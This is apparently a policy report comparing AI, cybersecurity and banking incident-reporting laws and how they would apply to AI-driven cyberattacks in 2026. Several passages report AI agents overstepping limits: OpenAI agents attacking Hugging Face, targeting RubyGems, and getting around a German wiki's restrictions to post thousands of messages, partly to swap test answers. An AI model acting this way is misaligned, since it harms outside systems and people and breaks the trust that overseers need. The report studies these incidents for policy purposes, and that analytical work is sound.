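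Bonta wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation of the competition law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

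Bonta also argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure. His argument is compatible with Cal OES's view that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, because a public nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares and does not depend on SB 53's figures for casualties and damage.

The suit may establish what OpenAI knew in May, which the outside researchers agreed not to investigate. The state's investigation has already produced more information, including the figure of more than 80 incidents, than the state is known to have received through the SB 53 portal. A lawsuit can punish a company for poor safeguards and deter others, but it comes too late to give a hospital time to prepare. Bonta filed this one four months after the attack.

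### The five questions

SB 53 requires a report of injury, catastrophic harm or a dangerous form of deception, but not of a new ability alone, however much that ability changes the risks to others.

The 15-day and 24-hour periods both start when the developer discovers the incident, so an inattentive developer gets more time than a careful one. Hugging Face noticed this attack before OpenAI did.

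Cal OES receives the incident reports, though a 24-hour notice may go to another authority. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come through the portal, Snow did not say, but answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. He had already acknowledged that the state knew of the recent incidents from voluntary public disclosures.

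SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the people exposed. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list victims or infrastructure owners among the recipients. Cal OES can reach some of them. It pays for California's public bodies to join an ISAC for state and local governments, and it has been contacting water districts, of which the state has more than 1,300. But SB 53 does not require it to pass on a developer's report through either channel.

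A report would create a confidential record, and a large developer that failed to file one could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Since the state decided that OpenAI had no duty to report, the public record consists mainly of the companies' own disclosures, the researchers' limited review and the allegations in Bonta's complaint.

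## Notification duties in the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 mostly requires a report after a model has hurt someone. The EU's AI Act has a similar duty, but it also requires companies to give notice much earlier, when they know they will train a very large model. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add another such duty on January 1, 2027.

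### Two weeks' notice of a very large model

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (roughly, those powerful enough to do harm on a large scale). A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computational operations. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after a model meets the test or it becomes known that it will. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the act, but the text as of July 27, 2026 keeps this deadline.

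A worked example shows how early the notice can come. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. If the company used 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it would cross the EU threshold after about 29 days and finish training after about 35.

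The company would have to start counting its two weeks before day 29. It has to reserve the chips in advance, and the act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, gives this planning as a reason to expect early notice. If the company settled its plans a month before training began, the notice would be due about seven weeks before the model was finished.

Officials learn from this notice that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. The quarterly notices that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have had the same limitation. Anthropic probably used more than 10^25 operations on each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If so, notices based on computation would have looked much the same for both models, although Mythos Preview was far better at attacking software.

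### Objections to counting computation

Computation measures the effort that went into a model, but models can become more capable without more of it. Developers can use better data and methods with the same amount of computation, and they can give a finished model new tools, such as a web browser, without training it further. Small models can also cause trouble. One of the models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests was below California's threshold.

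The act partly addresses this, because passing the computation threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission has written that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. In principle, the two-week notice requirement also applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its size. However, the meaning of "high-impact" is open to dispute, whereas a company can easily check whether it has passed 10^25 operations.

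A fixed threshold also goes out of date. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. As chips improve, more companies will be able to afford to train such models, and the Commission could receive notices about models that are no longer remarkable. The Commission can change the threshold, and a developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter class.

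Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company reports. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results. The Commission can designate a model that a developer failed to report, but it has to find out about the model first.

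The best reason to count computation anyway is that it shows regulators early which developers to watch. Regulators need a second source of information to learn what those developers' models can do.

### The model report

That source is the Safety and Security Model Report, which comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the act, and others can comply in their own way. OpenAI has signed the Code, and Anthropic has committed to it.

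Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the report's contents, including how the model behaves, what risks the company found, how it reduced them and what outside evaluators concluded. The company must update the report as the risks change.

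This report is the closest thing in EU law to a notice of a capability jump. If Anthropic had been about to sell Mythos Preview across Europe in April, its report would have had to address the model's hacking ability. But the deadline depends on when the model goes on sale, so a company that finds a dangerous ability and responsibly holds the model back can delay the report for as long as it does so.

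### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 55 of the act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code sets deadlines in days, which vary with the harm.

| What happened | Time for the first report |
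|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two-day reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident, even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause. The developer therefore can't wait until its investigation is finished to report the incident.

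The word "irreversible" in the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* could delay some reports. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and engineers restored it six hours later, the developer might argue that the disruption was reversible and the two-day deadline did not apply. The five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would probably still cover the attack, but three more days is a long time for other grid operators running the same equipment.

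The Code also seems to reach further than the act. The act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law and serious damage to property (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A break-in that causes none of these is hard to fit into that definition, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious breaches. Hennis adds that the act does not mention near misses. Under the Code, a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its model report, but the company does not have to report each one.

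### What the AI Office heard in 2026

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. On July 31, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, the Commission knew of OpenAI's role before July 21. California's emergency office, by contrast, learned of the recent incidents from public disclosures. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

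In another case, independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report.

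Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German website the same month. The agents were allowed to read the site, a wiki for programmers, but they got around its restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages, partly to swap answers to test questions. On September 7, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said "we have indeed received an incident report", according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) named OpenAI as the sender. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have sent something that did not count as a formal filing.

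Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the one case it clearly reported was also the worst. Hennis, who accepts that OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, thinks the company reported more than it had to. The Code makes such reporting easier, because signatories recognize that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Neither reading can be confirmed or ruled out while the Commission does not disclose when it received the report and under which provision.

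The public record shows conversations about Mythos but no formal notice. On April 17, ten days after the launch, the Commission said it was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). In May, the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Mythos without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. By June 1, the Commission described its meetings on the subject as productive. Regardless of what Anthropic filed, the Commission, like the German banks, knew about the model but could not test it.

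### Models outside the European market

Anthropic may not have owed a notice for Mythos in April. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the professional association IAPP, the EU AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before then. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have made the same point about the summer's break-ins, arguing that the research exemption puts testing out of the act's reach.

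The Commission takes a broader view of at least some duties. Regnier said in April that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". His statement does not settle whether the company must also notify anyone of those risks.

The advance notice makes the exemption harder to interpret. A notice due before training ends concerns a model that nobody has sold yet, so exempting every unreleased model would make the early deadline pointless. The duty can sensibly be read as applying only to companies that plan to sell the model in Europe. On that reading, a company that used a model only internally, or offered it only to American partners, would have a good case for not giving notice. Anthropic's case became weaker in June, when European organizations reportedly began to receive Mythos.

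The act may have applied more clearly to the Hugging Face attack because one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released generally on July 9. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. If the attack had involved only the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the act did not apply, although the victims would have been no better off.

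### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can request documents, get access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

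Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Companies can also be fined for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This could matter a good deal because the system relies on what developers declare.

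Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of such requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had taken place, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

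Those follow-up questions suggest that the incident reports had not given officials a full count. The unit with the new powers had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to The Next Web, so it can't easily search for incidents that companies leave out.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act closer to SB 53.

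The RAISE Act requires reports of critical safety incidents, a term that covers the same four kinds of event as in California. New York would probably have had as much trouble as California applying it to the Hugging Face attack, and a new ability alone does not trigger a report in either state.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The reasonable-belief rule stops a company from gaining time by delaying its formal conclusion, though an inattentive developer still gets more time than a careful one. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

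Ordinary reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Large developers must also send it quarterly risk summaries like California's, and they need the office's agreement to use a different schedule. The office may accept reports made under a federal law or guidance document if the federal standard is at least as strict, but it must receive a copy at the same time as the federal authorities.

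BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Polk, as in California, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but enforcement is aimed at the large ones.

### The five questions

| Question | EU advance notice | EU incident report | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the notice? | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
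| How long does the clock run? | Two weeks from meeting the test, or from knowing that the model will | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Who receives it? | The Commission | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or another authority for urgent notices |
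| Who must warn those exposed? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What record or penalty follows? | A public list of models with systemic risk; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | A report to the AI Office; the same fines | A confidential report; up to $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these reporting duties requires the developer or the regulator to warn infrastructure owners. The EU's two-day deadline is meant for damage to services such as power and water, but the report goes to the AI Office, and Article 55 does not require the office to alert other operators that the same model could attack. National authorities may be better placed to warn them, but they receive a report only "as appropriate".

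New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering the incident's severity and whether the danger continues. A city-owned water system might count as a governmental entity, but a private hospital would not. The office's public summaries, which start in 2028, will leave out names and anything that could compromise a developer's cybersecurity.

The EU's list of models with systemic risk is the only information produced under these duties that any infrastructure owner can read. A utility can learn from it that a model is in the class with stricter rules, but not that the model has become able to break into the utility's control systems.

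## Cybersecurity: incident and vulnerability reporting

The AI laws in California, New York and the EU place their duties on the company that trained the model, while cybersecurity laws mostly place them on the breached organization or the maker of a flawed product. People in cybersecurity have also argued for decades about how to warn the owners of vulnerable systems without helping attackers, a problem that AI companies now share.

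### CIRCIA's deadlines

CIRCIA, the 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at infrastructure owners, requires an organization to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. An organization that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* also forbids CISA to demand an incident report sooner than 72 hours, so the agency could not shorten the deadline even for an attack spreading from one power company to the next.

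Under CISA's draft rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), an incident would be reportable if it substantially compromises a system or its data, seriously affects safety, significantly disrupts operations, or comes through a compromised supplier. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, note that the affected system does not itself have to be critical, and that companies fear the rule will overwhelm CISA with trivial reports.

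The draft covers organizations in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and water, that are too big to count as small businesses. The government measures size by employees or annual receipts, depending on the industry (DLA Piper, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* puts the cutoffs at 100 to 1,500 employees, or $2.5 million to $47 million in annual receipts. Smaller organizations are also covered if they meet a test for their sector, as many hospitals and communications providers would. A water system would be covered if it served more than 3,300 people, which most American systems don't.

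About 30,000 organizations would qualify by size alone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). Many companies want CISA to drop the size test, but the draft has no sector tests for dams, food and agriculture, or oil and natural gas. Without the size test, CISA would have to write them or leave those sectors largely uncovered.

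CISA estimates that the whole scheme would cover up to 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, costing industry $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion, according to Utility Dive. That is about 52 reports a day at a combined cost of roughly $12,000 each, including keeping records and learning the rules.

To encourage organizations to report incidents, Congress barred lawsuits based solely on filing a report, made the reports inadmissible as evidence, and exempted them from public records laws. These protections do not cover the incident itself, so customers can still sue over it.

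If CISA suspects that an organization has failed to make a required report, it can ask for information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, its director can issue a subpoena. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under the U.S. Code, CISA may also give prosecutors and regulators what it learns from a subpoena, so an organization that waits for a subpoena loses much of its protection. The process does not apply to state and local governments, so a city-owned water system could have a duty to report but face no subpoena for ignoring it.

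### The unfinished rule

Infrastructure owners don't have to do any of this yet, because the duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The legal deadline for issuing the rule passed in October 2025, and CISA then missed targets in May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on November 10 the review was still pending and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. The final text was not public in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so nobody outside government knows how much CISA has narrowed the rule.

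CISA received hundreds of comments on the draft, and lawmakers criticized its breadth. A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security then delayed public meetings from March to June. The new rule also has to fit in with many others. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a federal count of 52 national reporting requirements, in force or proposed. CIRCIA excuses an organization that already sends similar information to another agency, but the draft did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into this problem, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

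The delay counts against formal duties. Anthropic briefed officials within weeks of first testing Mythos Preview, but in November, more than four and a half years after CIRCIA became law, no hospital or utility had yet been required to report under it. If Congress passed a law on capability jumps in early 2027 and it took as long to implement, nobody would have to comply before autumn 2031.

Much of the delay, though, comes from how Congress wrote CIRCIA. It left CISA to define who must report and what, and those definitions caused most of the disputes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act includes its main definitions, and its reporting duty began on schedule, 21 months after the act entered into force. EU lawmakers had their arguments earlier, while negotiating the act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. A law on capability jumps should be easier to put into effect than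 either act, because it would bind perhaps a dozen developers instead of 316,000 organizations.

Voluntary warnings can also depend on Congress, because a 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the law for ten years, citing threats from AI.

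### Staged reports under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers medium-sized and large organizations in 18 sectors, along with some smaller ones. An organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. In the early warning, which can be brief, the organization states whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries might be affected. Where possible, the national response team should reply within 24 hours with initial advice.

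This largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's worry that deadlines lead to hasty analysis, because an organization can report an attack before it understands it. CIRCIA also lets organizations add to their reports later, but CISA may receive no report for the first three days.

NIS2 is also broader than CIRCIA. It treats an incident as significant if it could cause severe disruption, even if it hasn't yet. When a serious threat might affect an organization's customers, the organization must tell them how to protect themselves, which is one of the few legal duties anywhere to warn people before harm occurs.

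The EU has also had delays. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state had to write it into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 states that had not finished.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A software flaw that no attacker has used is the nearest thing in cybersecurity to a capability jump, because the danger exists before any incident. Researchers usually handle such flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

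1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and tells the product's maker privately. If several makers share the flaw, or one doesn't answer, the finder can go through a coordinator such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and works out how serious it is and which versions have it.
3. They settle on a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center normally gives 45.
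4. The maker writes and tests a patch.
5. The maker releases the patch with a public notice. The flaw gets a standard reference number so that everyone can tell which one is meant.
6. Users install the patch, and the finder publishes the details, often after a further delay.

In most countries, no law requires a finder to follow these steps. The finder presses a slow maker to act by stating an intention to publish when the deadline passes.

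The notice in step 5 reaches attackers at the same time as infrastructure owners. An attacker can often work out what the patch fixed by comparing the old and new versions of the program. A water plant that can install patches only during its yearly maintenance shutdown may then be exposed for months.

The private stage can also leave out people who ought to know. In June 2017, Project Zero told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that let programs read data they should not be able to see. Intel told a group of customers that, according to the Wall Street Journal, included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. It did not tell the US government's cyber response team, which learned about the flaws from news reports in January 2018. Like Anthropic with its Australian briefings, Intel broke no law.

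In 2025 Project Zero began trying a partial remedy. About a week after it reports a flaw, it publicly names the maker and the product and gives the deadline, but keeps the technical details private. The team mainly wanted to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. A similar notice about the withheld cryptography findings would have named the algorithm.

### Europe's 24-hour duty

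The Cyber Resilience Act turns some of this custom into law. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer has had to report a flaw in one of its products once it learns that attackers are exploiting it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out three stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that organizations that look after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop the products.

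The notice goes through one online platform to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). That team passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how to reduce the risk. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRT can inform them itself, according to the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). None of the AI laws has an equivalent. But the act sets no deadline in hours for telling users, so a controller manufacturer could warn officials on Monday and still dispute how soon it had to tell a power company.

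The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a customer complaint or a news report can start the time limit for reporting. The duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. A water plant with 20-year-old controllers might therefore learn of a flaw that nobody will fix, and could disconnect the controller from the network.

The duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. According to the act's preamble, flaws found in good-faith testing should not require a notice. Under this provision, a manufacturer therefore does not have to report a severe flaw that it learns about from a good-faith researcher, but it has 24 hours to report a minor flaw that criminals are exploiting.

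### Do reports give states a stock of weapons?

EU lawmakers kept the trigger narrow partly because security experts have warned for years that a government could use the details it collects about unpatched flaws to break into other people's systems, and that anyone who stole those details could do the same.

China provides the best evidence for this. Since September 2021, companies there that make software or network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. They must report even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no patch exists. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares these reports with bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably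 helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws.

The rule puts unpatched flaws within reach of people whose job is to exploit them. The evidence doesn't prove that any particular report led to an attack, because Chinese hackers were already skilled at finding flaws and outsiders can't see what happened to each reported flaw.

It can also punish ordinary disclosure. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool used in a vast number of programs, and reported the flaw to the foundation that maintains the tool. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told officials promptly.

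The United States has no such reporting law, but it has kept its own stock of secret security flaws that its intelligence agencies find or buy. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a board of officials from departments including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is to intelligence agencies or police. The government then either tells the maker or keeps the flaw secret and reconsiders every year. The White House published these rules in 2017 as policy rather than statute, and they have exceptions.

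The NSA's record shows the harm that stockpiling vulnerabilities can do. According to the Washington Post, the agency used a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in May criminals used the tool to spread ransomware called WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. Many of the victims had not installed the patch, and earlier disclosure would have given them years longer to install it.

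The NSA has said it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through its earlier internal review. According to an official count published in 2025, the whole government made 39 disclosures in 2023. Neither figure shows how many flaws the government kept secret or how dangerous they were.

The EU's duty gives governments less useful information, because manufacturers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. Other attackers could still use those flaws before a patch arrives. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, a page on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, calls the resulting register "an extraordinary target". A CSIRT can delay sharing a sensitive notice with other countries, and in the most exceptional cases ENISA does not immediately receive the full text.

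CIRCIA has a milder version of the problem. According to Fein and colleagues, participants in the June meetings worried about CISA collecting descriptions of companies' defenses and unfixed flaws in one place, and CISA seemed willing to ask for less. Theft is a real risk, since in January 2024 intruders broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that they took any.

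The objection is therefore strong against rules that collect unexploited flaws, especially where spies can read them, but much weaker against a duty to report a capability jump. A notice that a model could turn browser flaws into working attacks would not need to include the flaws. The notice might prompt an intelligence agency to ask for the model, which would be more useful to the agency than a list of flaws, but the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April without any such notice.

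### When a model finds thousands of flaws

Even if every law described above had been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report the more than 10,000 serious flaws that it and its partners found with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not suffered an incident, so CIRCIA and NIS2 would not have required a report. The Cyber Resilience Act would not have applied either, because Anthropic did not make the flawed products and no malicious actor was known to have exploited the flaws. Anthropic told maintainers voluntarily, following coordinated disclosure.

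From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix flaws during a product's support period. If they find a flaw in a component, they will also have to tell whoever maintains it. This would partly address Corman's concern about open-source parts inside industrial equipment.

A Chinese manufacturer that received one of Anthropic's reports would have 48 hours to report the flaw to its government. So Anthropic would have to choose between letting Chinese officials learn about an unpatched flaw and leaving the manufacturer's customers exposed. Some of those customers may be hospitals or utilities outside China.

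Any unknown flaw that the NSA itself found with Mythos Preview should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose review board would decide whether to tell the flawed product's maker. Infrastructure owners have no seat on the board, but the Department of Homeland Security could argue for them.

Much more of the law applies after the first attack. Suppose that criminals use one of the flaws to stop the pumps at a German water utility, and that the utility and the pump controller's manufacturer both realize this at noon on Monday. Both would have to send an early warning by noon on Tuesday, the utility under NIS2 and the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer would also have to inform its other customers. If the attack happened in Ohio after CIRCIA's rule took effect, a privately owned utility would have until noon on Thursday to report it.

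The word "malicious" could be a problem if the attacker were an AI agent acting without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If such an agent broke in through a flaw in a commercial product, the product's manufacturer might argue that no malicious actor had exploited the flaw.

Even perfect reporting of individual flaws would not reveal the capability jump. Each maintainer would learn about the flaws in its own code, but nobody would have to tell infrastructure owners that one model had found 10,000 flaws in a few months. That number would justify a utility hiring staff or making repairs sooner. NIS2's duty to warn customers of serious threats comes closest to requiring such a warning, but it binds only organizations in the covered sectors, and a company that trains AI models may fall outside them.

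### The five questions

| Question | CIRCIA | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | China's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the notice? | A substantial incident or a ransom payment | A significant incident | An exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting a product's security | A flaw in the company's product |
| How long does the clock run? | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a payment | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | 48 hours from learning of the flaw |
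| Who receives it? | CISA | A national response team or authority | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry |
| Who must warn those exposed? | CISA | The organization, where its customers are at risk | The manufacturer | The company must tell users who may be affected |
| What record or penalty follows? | A confidential report; subpoena, then contempt of court | Fines of up to at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organizations | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Official orders and fines |

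Coordinated disclosure and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process don't fit in the table because neither places a legal duty on the finder. In both, the finder tells the product's maker first, if it tells anyone, and infrastructure owners wait for the maker to act.

CIRCIA's rules for passing on warnings are more specific than anything in the AI laws. CISA must review each report immediately and share it within 24 hours with the federal agencies responsible for the affected sector. If a report points to a continuing threat, the U.S. Code requires CISA to send anonymized warnings and advice rapidly to "appropriate stakeholders", which lets the agency decide who receives them. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Mascellino that "one organization's detection is another's protection". But the act sets no fixed deadline for warning other infrastructure owners, and CISA would have to handle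 about 52 reports a day with its reduced staff.

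## Finance: incident reporting by banks and markets

US banks have had to report serious computer incidents to federal regulators since May 2022, while CIRCIA's reporting duty for covered infrastructure owners has not yet begun. Banks also deal with the same officials year-round, which affects how well both formal notices and informal calls work.

### The 36-hour notice

A bank has 36 hours to notify its main federal regulator once it determines that an incident is reportable. An incident is reportable if it threatens the bank's service to a material share of its customers, a business line whose failure would cost the bank a lot of money, or US financial stability. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the rule jointly in the Federal Register.

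The notice can be very short. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the rule doesn't specify a format or content, so a phone call or an email will do. As with NIS2's early warning, a bank can report an outage before it knows the cause. The drawback is that the public learns little about the reporting system. The regulators expected about 150 notices a year when they wrote the rule, but they don't appear to publish how many they receive or how many arrive late.

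The rule appears to remain in force. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-16* (2026), on a proposal to trim the agency's regulations, lists parts 24, 43 and 128 of its rulebook but not part 53, which contains the incident rule.

### Warning the banks directly

Companies that process data or run online banking for banks have a separate duty to warn the banks themselves. According to JD Supra, the regulators first proposed requiring this warning "immediately" but settled on "as soon as possible", which gives a provider some time to work out what has happened. The provider must tell a contact the bank has chosen, or the bank's chief executive and chief information officer if it hasn't chosen one.

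The provider only has to judge whether the disruption meets the four-hour test. Each bank then decides how much the disruption matters to its own business and whether to notify its regulator.

An AI developer could owe infrastructure owners a similar notice. Under such a duty, once tests showed how well Mythos Preview could attack browsers, Anthropic would have had to tell each owner's chosen contact as soon as possible. Anthropic would not have had to estimate the danger to any particular hospital, which would decide for itself whether to speed up its updates or disconnect some equipment.

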